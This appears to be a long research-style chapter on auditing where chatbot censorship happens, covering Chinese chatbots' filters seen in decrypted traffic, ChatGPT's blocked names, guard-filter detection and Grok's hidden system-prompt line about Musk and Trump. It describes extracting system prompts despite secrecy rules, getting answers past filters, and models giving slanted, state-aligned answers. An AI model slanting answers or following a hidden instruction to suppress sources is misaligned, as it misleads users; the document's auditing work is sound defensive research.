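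Quantization can change what a model censors without the change showing up in tests. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, which Perplexity had retrained to remove R1's censorship. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics, many of them sensitive in China, that the 16-bit version did not refuse. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been serving the quantized version, a problem that was fixed by 8 April 2025. An auditor who had compared that API with the 16-bit download could easily have attributed the extra refusals to a filter instead of quantization.

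API-TAIL is meant not to flag an endpoint just for using a default system prompt. Yet it flagged one endpoint documented as adding its own prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A second such endpoint, which also used 4-bit weights and ignored the temperature setting, was flagged in under 1% of short-answer audits and 53% of long-answer ones. So an endpoint that passes may still add a hidden instruction, and a flag could result from either a hidden instruction or a different model.

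Wang and colleagues' own method can help to distinguish a changed system prompt from changed weights. It compares which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three calendar programs. System prompts affect this choice less than they affect the wording of answers, and the method raised only 1 false alarm in the 15 comparisons described above. It did worse with a longer prompt of the kind used to run software agents, raising false alarms for 2 of 6 models.

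The other check uses the number of prompt tokens that an API reports for billing. If this exceeds the auditor's own count, the provider may have added text. Wang and colleagues found a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens at 9 of 75 endpoints. An instruction about Chinese politics could fit in 25 tokens but not in one. Wu and colleagues found surpluses of 4,200 to 60,000 tokens at five of 20 resellers, but could not tell whether these reflected added text or altered accounting. The count also doesn't reveal the wording of any added text, which auditors have to recover by other means, as with xAI's Grok chatbot.

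### Neutral prompts, then sensitive ones

These results suggest a two-part design, though none of the studies above ran it. The auditor first compares the hosted service with the local copy on neutral prompts to check that both run the same model, then repeats the comparison on sensitive prompts.

| Neutral prompts | Sensitive prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Any censorship that appears is in the weights |
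| Same | Different | A filter or instruction that acts on the subject, or a change in the weights too small for the neutral prompts to reveal |
| Different | Different | Unclear: a different model, different settings or a permanent system prompt |
| Different | Same | A difference in the model or its settings that doesn't noticeably affect censorship |

Finding no difference doesn't prove that the two models are the same, so the auditor needs enough prompts to make a real difference likely to show. The neutral prompts should also resemble the sensitive ones. Gao and colleagues flagged more endpoints with coding tasks and general instructions than with Wikipedia passages, so a service that passes the test on encyclopedia text might still differ on political questions for reasons unrelated to censorship. Matched prompts about protests in other countries would be better controls than encyclopedia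 text.

The auditor should mix the two sets and send them over the same period, because results can change within weeks. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven had gained or lost a flag.

If the hosted and local answers differ only on sensitive prompts, the auditor can run the local copy at 8 and 4 bits on those prompts. If neither version reproduces the refusals, quantization is an unlikely cause. The auditor can also compare token counts. Extra tokens only on sensitive prompts would suggest that the service adds an instruction when it detects the subject.

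Counting outright refusals in each copy is enough when the service refuses questions. The rank test is more useful when the service answers every question, because it can detect that the answers differ from the local copy's. The auditor would still have to read the answers to find out whether the difference is political. Outsiders can't use this design on ByteDance's own Doubao service because they have no reference copy.

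## Network traffic from five Chinese chatbots

An auditor without a copy of a model's weights can still record what the company's servers send to the browser. The servers sometimes send more than the browser displays, and the difference can expose a filter. Ablove and colleagues recorded this traffic for the web versions of five Chinese chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They presented the study in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference, but made their main recordings from 9 to 16 March 2025.

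### Recording what the browser receives

The researchers worked with three experts on information controls in China to write 80 potentially sensitive questions. They prepared each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, then asked every service all 240 versions five times with web search turned on, for a total of 1,200 tests per service. For DeepSeek, they tested the V3 model, not R1.

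A script operated each chat page the way a person would. It opened a new chat so that earlier questions would not influence the answer, typed the question one character at a time, sent it and saved the text on the screen. If a service rejected a question because of too many requests, the script resubmitted it later so that a usage limit would not be counted as censorship.

Browsers and chat services encrypt the traffic between them. Because the researchers controlled the browser, they could place themselves between it and the service as a "man in the middle" and decrypt the data. This let them see what left the company's servers, but not what happened inside them. They then searched the recorded traffic for the text of each question and, for each service, identified which messages carried the search results, the answer and any error. Finally, they compared the answer in the traffic with the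 one on the screen.

Ablove and colleagues accessed the services from the United States, according to their conference slides. In February 2025 they also tested from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where the services implemented blocking in the same way. The companies were therefore applying these filters to people abroad. Users in mainland China may face stricter filters, which these tests would not detect.

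### How to recognise each kind of block

All five services send the answer to the browser in small pieces as the model writes it, and the browser adds each piece to the page. When the researchers asked what caused the Opium Wars, for example, Qwen's first piece was "The Opium" and its second was "Wars were". In a normal chat, the traffic contains the question, usually some search results, the pieces of the answer, and then an end marker. The researchers classified each block by where this sequence broke off.

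| Service | Block at the input | Block during the output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The finish reason is "content_filter" and no answer text arrives | Part of the answer arrives, then the finish reason is "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop" |
| Kimi | An error named "kimi.completion.content-filter", with no answer text | The same error after part of the answer |
| Qwen | The server rejects the request with error 400, "data-inspection-failed", and names the stage as "input" | The same error code partway through the answer, with the stage named as "output" |
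| Doubao | Only a stock sentence arrives, along with a pop-up suggesting another subject | The answer breaks off into the stock sentence, and the same pop-up appears |
| Baidu-Chat | A pop-up suggests another subject, and neither a search nor an answer begins | The whole answer arrives, but the page displays only part of it |

These fields are most useful when the screen is ambiguous. DeepSeek blocked inputs without a warning or pop-up, so a user could not tell a block from a refusal written by the model. In the traffic, the model's refusal arrives as a complete answer, while a block carries the filter's finish reason.

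Alibaba's documentation supports the reading of Qwen's error. Alibaba Cloud lists "DataInspectionFailed" among its API errors, with separate messages for inappropriate input and inappropriate output. The error is not specific to politics. An example on Alibaba Cloud's page about a guardrails service shows the output version in response to a request for a plan to rob a bank. An auditor who sees this code knows that a content check flagged something, but needs matched control prompts to show that the check treats political subjects differently.

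Blocks can also happen around the search step. Baidu-Chat sometimes announced what it was going to search for and then closed the connection without sending any results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes sent search results but no answer. DeepSeek followed the results with its content-filter error, and Kimi sent an instruction to remove them, followed by its own error. Baidu-Chat sent a refusal all at once, whereas it sends answers in pieces.

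The evidence for Doubao and Baidu-Chat is less direct, because neither service sent an explicit error. Doubao's traffic contained a numerical risk field with values from 0 to 13, and every block had the value 1, 5, 6 or 13. This field could help determine whether the written refusals that Liu and colleagues got from Doubao came from a filter or from training. If the same refusals appeared on Doubao's website without a pop-up or any of these four values, training would be the more likely source.

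### An answer that reached the browser but not the user

When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the traffic contained a complete answer, which named Xi Jinping and gave his title of president and his position in the Communist Party. The screen instead showed a message about a problem connecting to Qwen2.5-Max and a warning that the "output text data may contain inappropriate content".

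The recording rules out a technical fault, which a user might have suspected. It also rules out a refusal by the model, because the model had already given a correct answer. The answer doesn't criticize Xi or the government, so the filter may have reacted to Xi's name alone.

DeepSeek blocked the same question at the output in at least four of five runs in each language. Kimi blocked it at the input in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese. An auditor therefore can't assume that two companies block a question at the same point.

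A second Qwen example in the slides shows the whole sequence. When the researchers asked about mass surveillance in China, Qwen sent links to pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*, then began an answer that described the detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. The text stopped in the middle of a sentence about surveillance cameras, the inspection error arrived, and the page displayed the content warning.

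### How much each service blocked

The table counts a question as blocked if the service blocked it in at least one of the five runs. Each language version counts separately.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Share of all blocks that came during output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | 79% |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | 53% |
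| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | 62% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11% |

The paper's text gives 143 as the number of DeepSeek's input blocks, but this is an error. DeepSeek had 230 blocks in all, and 143 is 62.2% of them, the share that the paper reports for output blocks. The other 87 blocks came at the input or after the search.

The study counts only filters that leave a trace, not trained refusals or slanted answers, so a company that censored entirely through training would score zero. Doubao's low total therefore does not show that it is the most open of the five.

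Baidu-Chat's high total is also uncertain because the researchers identified its output blocks by an incomplete display, not an error. These blocks made up about half of all the output blocks in the study. In one example from the slides, the browser received about 250 words on the Cultural Revolution and showed only the first 28. A slow or faulty page could produce the same result. The researchers argue against this explanation because particular questions lost their answers repeatedly. Baidu-Chat did block 13 questions at the output in all five runs, but most of its output blocks occurred in some runs and not others. All 80 questions were potentially sensitive, so the study has no baseline for how often Baidu-Chat's page cuts off answers on ordinary topics such as cooking.

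Responses to particular questions differed more between languages than the totals show. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions at the input in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. When asked in English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but it usually answered both in full in either form of Chinese.

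### Why some blocks repeat and others don't

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input in one run, it did so in all five. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese, along with a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June.

Output blocks were far less consistent. Across the five services, 349 combinations of a service and a question had at least one output block, but only 29 of them (8%) had one in all five runs. On average, the block occurred in about 2.3 of the five runs, so a single test would have missed it more than half the time.

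The difference fits what each kind of filter checks. Input filters check the user's question, which was identical in every run, while output filters check the model's answer, which varies. One answer to a question about Chinese history may name a banned subject while the next leaves it out. Output blocks were most consistent for questions that almost force the model to mention something sensitive, such as Xi's name.

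The figure of 29 probably understates how reliably the services blocked these questions, because a service could block the same question at the output in one run and after the search in another. Kimi blocked 30 questions after the search, 121 times in total, or in about four runs out of five.

Five runs can also miss a block. If a question triggers the filter 10% of the time, the probability that none of the five runs is blocked is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it triggers the filter 50% of the time, that probability is 3%. The totals in the table are therefore minimums, especially for the services that relied on output filters.

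### Search results as evidence

When a service blocked a question after searching, the links had already reached the browser. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per question, Baidu-Chat about 24, DeepSeek 18, Doubao 6 and Qwen 5. Researchers can use these lists to check whether a search leaves out unwelcome sites, which is otherwise very hard to see.

The researchers took the ten most common web domains for each service, 33 different ones in all, and found that China's national firewall blocks seven, including Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and *China Digital Times*, a site that tracks Chinese censorship. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen all returned links to several of the seven, so their searches were not limited to sites accessible in China. The paper's breakdown lists none for Baidu-Chat, which drew 45% of its links from Baidu's own domain. Censorship could explain this, but so could a search company's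 commercial interest in favouring its own pages, and the list of links doesn't show which.

Links to blocked sites do not seem to have triggered the blocks that came after the search. At this stage, Kimi blocked 15% of the searches that returned a Wikipedia link, compared with 13% of all completed searches. The filter may instead have checked the text of the results, the question, or an answer that the server had written but not yet sent.

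That last possibility affects all the categories in the study. The traffic shows when a block became visible to the browser, which may be later than when the filter acted, and it doesn't show what text the filter checked. For instance, some of Doubao's input blocks arrived after a message that it had "completed thinking". The model may have produced text that the server held back, or the server may always send that message. The input blocks were perfectly consistent, which is evidence against held-back answers as the general explanation, because a filter that checked a new answer each time would probably have let some through.

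### What a retraction shows

Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes briefly displayed an answer, then replaced it with an error message. As in Fortune's test of the DeepSeek app, a retraction shows that software outside the model removed the answer, because a model can't delete words from the user's screen. The main alternative explanation is a fault in the page or the connection, which an auditor can rule out by finding a filter error in the traffic or by getting the same replacement again.

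A retraction shows only that the model wrote the deleted words on that occasion, so the weights may still be censored. The deleted words may themselves be slanted. The hidden part of Baidu-Chat's answer on the Cultural Revolution called Mao an absolute ruler, but presented the period largely as a step towards a modern industrial society and mentioned no deaths. Slanted answers can also pass through the filters. In one of five runs, Qwen explained the removal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials, and no filter intervened. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes DeepSeek's official app as an already restricted model with filters around it.

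In a separate experiment, Ablove and colleagues got relevant answers past the filters for every question blocked at the input or output. This is better evidence that the models could discuss these subjects than a retraction is, though it still doesn't show that they would do so freely or accurately.

The absence of a retraction proves even less, because a service can check text before displaying it. *SentGuard* (2026), which presents a filter that checks answers sentence by sentence, compares the delays under three arrangements. If an answer has N tokens in M pieces, the model writes v tokens per second and each check takes D seconds, the total times are:

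- N/v + D, if the filter checks the finished answer once
- N/v + M × D, if the model waits while the filter checks each piece
- N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, if the model keeps writing while the filter checks the previous piece

Here Δ is how much longer it takes to check a piece than to write one, or zero if the check is faster. The average answer in the *SentGuard* tests had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 0.036 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a chatbot, the model needs 3.2 seconds to write the answer. Making it wait for every check adds 0.58 seconds. In the third arrangement, the model takes 0.2 seconds to write each piece, so every check finishes in time, Δ is zero, and the checks add only 0.036 seconds in total, which no user would notice.

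A filter like this keeps the forbidden sentence from both the user and anyone recording the traffic. Earlier sentences may already be on the screen, however, so the answer might end early. To avoid showing a partial answer, the service would have to withhold all the text until the answer was complete, which in this example would leave the screen blank for 3.2 seconds. The tests in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) suggest that filtering speed is no great obstacle either, since all the filters it measured could keep up, on average, with the models whose text they were checking.

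Companies could therefore close the leaks that made this study possible, and Ablove and colleagues warn that they may not last. If the traffic from one of these services stopped containing deleted answers, the company might have removed its output filter or started checking text before sending it. An auditor could look for a change in timing, such as a longer wait before the first words or text that arrives a full sentence at a time. Neither would be conclusive, because a busy server can cause both.

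The services were changing during the study. Baidu-Chat, for example, began to offer DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Putting the same questions to the same DeepSeek model on Baidu's site and on DeepSeek's own would be a useful test, but the researchers did not run it. If both sites ran the same version, differences in blocking would point to the companies' filters or system prompts.

### Newer evidence from 2026

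Later studies have reported errors from the companies' APIs instead of decrypting browser traffic. API errors are easier to collect, but researchers can't see a deleted answer unless the API has already sent part of it.

These errors suggest that input filters are no longer as consistent as they were in March 2025. Because Moonshot's filter for Kimi K3 was inconsistent, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* counted a prompt as blocked after a single block, but as passed only after three passes in a row. If the filter wrongly passed a prompt one time in eight, and the attempts were independent, three wrong passes in a row would happen only once in 512 tries. With this rule, finding the paragraphs that triggered the filter took only 105 requests. Since input filters can also be inconsistent, inconsistency alone no longer identifies an output filter.

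API errors can be specific enough to identify the same filter in unrelated studies. Z.ai's API returned error 1301 for the encyclopedia text in the guessing game. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* reports the same code for GLM 5, an earlier Z.ai model, after a question about Ralph Lauren's annual report, which also set off Moonshot's filter. Such blocks were rare on financial material. The researchers recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts with Chinese companies' models, and none with other companies' models. Fifteen of the 18 were the DeepSeek errors on Kweichow Moutai, which DeepSeek's API labelled "Content Exists Risk".

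DeepSeek's chat service was still retracting text in November 2026. Staff at the website AIthropology Lab put six questions about feminism in China to nine models, four of them Chinese, in Spanish and Chinese for *The answers that disappear* (2026). On the night of 17 November, they asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. They took a screenshot a few seconds later, when DeepSeek had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them, including reports of accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism". When they looked again, DeepSeek's usual message that the subject was beyond its scope had replaced the search results and reasoning.

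The deleted text, which was not hostile to the government, said that China's internet regulator targets the promotion of "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. This is accurate, and AIthropology Lab found that the regulator had announced it in January 2025.

Text disappeared twice in this one-night test, which is too little data to estimate how often DeepSeek retracts answers. The saved screen is still good evidence that a filter acted on this question, and it adds Spanish to the languages in which researchers have seen DeepSeek's filter operate. The screen doesn't show what triggered the filter. DeepSeek had not yet begun its final answer, so the trigger could have been a search result, the summary in its reasoning, or a delayed check of the question itself. A recording of the traffic would at least have shown which text arrived last before the filter's error.

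## Fixed refusal messages and who produced them

Without a recording of the traffic, an auditor can examine only the text of the reply. If many different questions produce the same refusal, word for word, a filter is a likely source, because a filter usually returns stored text, while a model composes each reply and tends to vary the wording.

### Names that stopped ChatGPT

Over the weekend of 30 November 2024, users found that OpenAI's ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". In the tests reported in 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and showed an error notice, and the chat ended. The names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. ZME Science also listed Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

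The block depended on the exact name. ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild", the banking heir who many users suspected was the reason for the block, but it stopped when it reached "David Mayer". According to 404 Media, the error also appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A simple search of the user's message would have missed the reversed name, so the best explanation is an output filter that stopped the answer once the name appeared.

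The problem affected only the consumer apps, not the API, according to Willison's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a blog post about Ars Technica's reporting. Meigo, a user of OpenAI's forum, reported the same in *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* after trying four OpenAI models through other companies' interfaces, but didn't name the models or say how often he tried. Both accounts put the block in ChatGPT's own software.

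OpenAI then confirmed this for one name, telling the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", ZME Science reported. In a second statement, which Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI’s ChatGPT crash at the name “David Mayer”?* quotes from TechCrunch, OpenAI attributed the flag to internal privacy tools. The company would not explain how the tools worked.

The repair is further evidence of a filter. By Tuesday 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" but still gave the old error for the other five names, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Deleting one entry from a list would have this result. It would be much harder to retrain a model within days to write one name while still refusing the other five.

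Some of the blocks lasted a long time. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* says a reader noticed the problem with Brian Hood in 2023, about a month after Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. In April 2025 the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) still got the same refusal message when it asked about Turley, even when it asked whether ChatGPT was not allowed to talk about him.

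The reasons for the other blocks are less certain. Turley had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him, and Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. But Techdirt found no such complaint from Zittrain and no clear explanation for Faber. One theory was that OpenAI had blocked people whose work the *New York Times* cited in its lawsuit against the company. 404 Media tried the names of several other writers cited in the suit and got no errors, so a citation alone was not enough to get a name blocked.

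When The Independent asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write "David Mayer", the chatbot suggested privacy concerns, biased data, incomplete datasets and a possible filtering problem. This was probably a guess, because a model doesn't normally have access to the records of a filter that runs outside it.

A later study suggests that the app and API differ on far more than a few names. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini through the web interfaces and the APIs, and found that the web interfaces consistently moderated more.

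### The filter's share of the refusals

ChatGPT's model could write the blocked names, so the filter caused all the errors. In many systems, both the filter and the model refuse some requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each contributed to the refusals.

They placed WildGuard, an open-source *guard filter*, in front of two open-weight models. A guard filter is itself a model, trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. For each test, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests. If WildGuard flagged the input, the system returned a fixed sentence and the model never received the request. A single reply therefore couldn't be both a block and a model refusal. The researchers counted exact copies of the fixed sentence as blocks, and an AI judge identified refusals among the model's own answers. They then calculated

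share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

In one test, the filter accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or about 45%, and the model accounted for the other 34. Someone who saw only the total would probably attribute all 62 to the filter.

The share ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what the filter could read:

| What WildGuard could read | Guard blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals | Guard's share |
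|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful request | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The request in the disguised form the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request in plain words | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two situations can occur in a real service. In the third, the researchers gave the filter the plain request behind the disguise, which a company's filter would not have. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators can create this third situation without noticing, because some published test software doesn't keep the disguised and plain requests separate.

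Model refusals fell from at least 34 to about 1 because WildGuard let very few requests through to the models, which had not changed. An input filter can therefore hide nearly all of a model's own restrictions. A 45% share doesn't mean that removing the filter would produce answers to 45% of the refused requests, because the model might refuse those requests too.

In another of their comparisons, the total number of refusals was a poor guide to how many the guard filter produced. With one filter in front of a model, the system refused 100 of 100 requests, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. With a different filter, the system refused 91, and the filter produced none of them.

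Zhang and colleagues noticed the split in data they had already collected, so they wrote down predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of settings. The predictions held, and a repeat of the main experiment gave almost the same counts. But the requests came from a general safety benchmark, so the percentages don't show how a Chinese company divides political censorship between its filter and its model.

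### Why outsiders can't calculate the share exactly

Zhang and colleagues ran the filter themselves, so they knew the exact refusal sentence it stored. They matched the whole sentence because a search for similar wording would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks. The AI judge could still make mistakes about the model's refusals, but a second round of judging changed the counts by at most one point.

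An outsider has to guess which sentences are stored, and a wrong guess can change the result considerably. Suppose that 10 of the 34 model refusals in the example shared the same wording, and an auditor mistook it for the filter's. The auditor would count 38 blocks and 24 model refusals, and would put the filter's share at 61% instead of 45%.

An output filter may also replace an answer that was already a refusal. The user would see only the filter's message, so even an exact count of those messages wouldn't show how often the model had refused first.

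Outsiders can improve their guesses with other clues. Zhang and colleagues cite Hackett and Garraghan (2026), who used server status codes, response times and the style of the wording to separate filter blocks from model refusals. Their method had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed blocks and no false alarms. The error codes in the browser traffic of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen are similar clues.

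### Identifying which filter a service uses

An outsider who has a copy of the filter a service might be using can test for it more directly. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such test, AP-Test. It uses prompts constructed so that one particular guard filter wrongly flags them as unsafe but other filters and models should accept them. If a chatbot refuses these harmless prompts, it is probably using that filter or a closely related one.

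AP-Test checks the input and output separately. The input test sends prompts directly to the chatbot. The output test gets the chatbot to repeat the same text in its answer, so that a filter on the output will check it.

The method then compares the chatbot's refusal rate, r, with the rate at which the known filter flags the same prompts, t:

match score = (min(r, t) / t)²

A score above 0.5 counts as a match. Because the score is a square, the chatbot has to refuse at least 71% as often as the filter would on its own. The threshold allows for some prompts that fail to trigger the filter in the full system.

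Yang, Wu and colleagues tried to detect four filters: WildGuard and three versions of Meta's LlamaGuard. They built 11 chatbots around Llama 3.1 and another 11 around GPT-4o. In each set, one chatbot had no added filter and ten had different filters. Both tests classified every chatbot correctly. They also worked on 36 chatbots with different combinations of input and output filters.

The output test had less room for error because it relies on the model to copy the text accurately. One chatbot that used LlamaGuard3 scored 0.44 on the test for LlamaGuard2, just below the threshold. The input test for the original LlamaGuard also gave high scores to two filters that another company built from it. The researchers count these as correct matches, so a positive result may identify a family of filters rather than an exact version.

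AP-Test works only on filters that are models the auditor can download, or on close derivatives of those models. It doesn't cover a company's private filter or a list of forbidden words, such as the one that probably blocked names in ChatGPT. An auditor who tested Kimi or Doubao for all four filters and found no match would learn only that the service probably doesn't use any of the four. The researchers tested AP-Test on chatbots they had assembled themselves, where they knew the right answer, and not on commercial services.

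### When identical wording misleads

A trained model can also repeat itself exactly, as R1 does with its template answers even in local copies. Repeating the question therefore helps identify the source of a refusal only if the model varies its wording. If a model uses its most common refusal 60% of the time, the probability that five refusals all use it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With 20 refusals, it is less than 1 in 25,000. But if training has made the model use that sentence 99% of the time, the probability that all 20 match is about 82%.

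An auditor can check whether a refusal is stored text by changing the subject, length and language of the question. A refusal that stays the same looks more like stored text than one that mentions the question's subject. This isn't conclusive, because a model can learn a general stock refusal and a filter can store a different sentence for each language. If a local copy of the model produces the same sentence, the wording is no evidence of a filter.

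The opposite mistake is to attribute a filter's text to the model. ChatGPT's "I'm unable to produce a response" is in the first person, as if the model had written it, and Doubao's filter inserts a stock sentence in place of the answer. A company could make its filter harder to spot by choosing at random from several stored sentences, or by having a second model write a new refusal each time. An auditor looking for exact repeats might then find none and wrongly conclude that the main model had refused.

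### Answers with no refusal to match

String matching finds almost nothing when a model answers with an approved account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine open-weight models that accept both pictures and text, seven from Chinese developers and two from elsewhere. The 200 test images covered ten subjects, including Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Forty-five were less sensitive controls, such as the standard portrait of Mao.

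The models described all 200 images and simplified versions of 14 of them. For 52 subjects, the researchers also compared showing the model a picture with naming the subject in text. They ran every task three times each in Chinese and English, which produced 21,708 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 judged each answer for refusal and, separately, for narrative steering (called "state-aligned framing" in the study).

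| Answers | Refusals | Narrative steering |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1% | 10.9% |
| Chinese prompts | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| English prompts | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| Subject shown as a picture | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Same subject named in text | 25.0% | 36.5% |

Refusals were slightly more common in English, but steering was nearly three times as common in Chinese. One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

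A program searching for typical refusal wording caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the steered answers. The table's percentages work out to about 2,370 steered answers, of which the program would have caught about 110. Three automatic checks based on wording and length, used together, still missed 83.5% of the steered answers.

The true amount of steering is probably higher. Three human experts labelled 200 of the answers, and Claude identified only 44% of those that most of the experts considered steered. A second AI judge, GPT-5.5, did about as well. But the experts often disagreed about steering (agreement score 0.39, compared with 0.97 for refusals), so their labels aren't a firm standard either.

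The comparison by country is also uncertain. Claude labelled 12.9% of the Chinese-developed models' answers as steered, compared with 4.0% for the other two models, a ratio of 3.2. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the ratio was only 1.6. With just two models in the comparison group, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, steering rose from 4.8% to 33.0% of answers, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. The models also differed in size and design, so the change may not be due only to how Alibaba trained them to handle politics.

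The results from Yang, Liu and colleagues make a word filter an unlikely cause of the steering, though the researchers did not look for the mechanism inside the models. The steered answers were fluent and specific to the picture, and the prompt asked only for a description, so it contained no sensitive words for a filter to detect. Even when reduced to a silhouette, a picture of a 1989 hunger strike produced steered answers in 9 of 54 trials, while silhouettes of a cat, a child and a formal portrait produced none.

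The weights are the more likely source, but this doesn't show that the developers deliberately trained the models to steer their answers. The two models from outside China also gave steered answers to 6.4% of the Chinese prompts, compared with 1.6% of the English ones. Some of the slant may therefore come from the Chinese-language text that models learn from before post-training.

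## Grok's hidden instructions and how they were checked

A system prompt can slant a chatbot's answers without leaving an error in the network traffic or a stock sentence in the reply. Outsiders who suspect a hidden instruction usually have to get its text and then show that it is real. The best-documented case involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and runs on his social network, X.

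### The line about Musk and Trump

Soon after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the chatbot named Elon Musk as the biggest source of misinformation on X, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). On 23 February, a user posting as Wyatt Walls shared a screenshot of an instruction: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In the post, which Latin Times reproduces, Walls described the line as part of the prompt that returns search results.

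Users saw the line because Grok displayed it. eWeek reports that a user asked Grok which instructions it followed when finding sources on who spreads the most disinformation on X. Grok's list included rules the user had not written, including the one about Musk and Trump.

An instruction like this is hard to notice from the answers alone, because Grok could still search and reply normally while leaving out pages that criticised the two men. The instruction was not fully effective, since VentureBeat reports that Walls still got Grok to criticise both men's posts on X.

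Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed the change on X. He said an employee had edited the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that xAI "immediately reverted it" once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

This confirmation makes the case unusually strong, because researchers studying other chatbots mostly had to infer where a restriction was implemented from refusals or error codes. Here Babuschkin, a senior engineer, named the component, and the company removed the restriction by reversing a change to it. He had little reason to invent the admission, since it embarrassed a company whose owner calls Grok "maximally truth-seeking". His account of who made the change, and why, is less certain because it suited the company and outsiders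 couldn't check it.

The size of the line's effect is also unknown. Nolan's article, published the day after Babuschkin's posts, quotes Grok as saying that Musk "amplifies disinformation", which is consistent with the line having been removed. But measuring the effect would require asking Grok the same questions repeatedly with and without the line.

### From open prompts to published ones

Babuschkin said in February that xAI kept its prompts open. In practice, users could get Grok to show them, although the prompt included a rule that Grok must never do so, as The Decoder points out. He said this rule was only meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

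xAI began publishing its prompts after a second incident. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and the bot began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. The Decoder (2025) dates the statement to 16 May.

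The published prompts were incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and Willison guessed that two lines in the published prompt were the cause. xAI instead blamed other lines, one of which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts.

### Checking whether recovered text is real

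A model asked for its instructions may copy them, paraphrase them, invent plausible ones, or describe habits it learned in training as if they were written rules. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to recover prompts from 41 models. They classified only 2% of the results, all from Grok, as verbatim. Another 29% were detailed paraphrases, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines.

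The simplest check is whether repeated attempts to extract the prompt produce the same text, since invented details should vary. Zheng and colleagues scored this agreement using embeddings and required a score of at least 0.7. All 41 models passed. In tests where the researchers knew the real prompt, agreement correlated closely with accuracy (r = 0.94).

That correlation comes from models that had a real prompt to reveal, so it doesn't show what agreement means when there is no prompt. A model can also be consistently wrong. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one in repeated attempts. Similarly, a model trained to avoid a subject might consistently report that its prompt forbids the subject, even when no prompt does. An auditor who trusted that report would conclude that the restriction was in the prompt when it was in the weights.

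A published prompt allows a more direct check. The text that Zheng and colleagues recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to xAI's published prompt. If a and b are the embeddings of the two texts, the score is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

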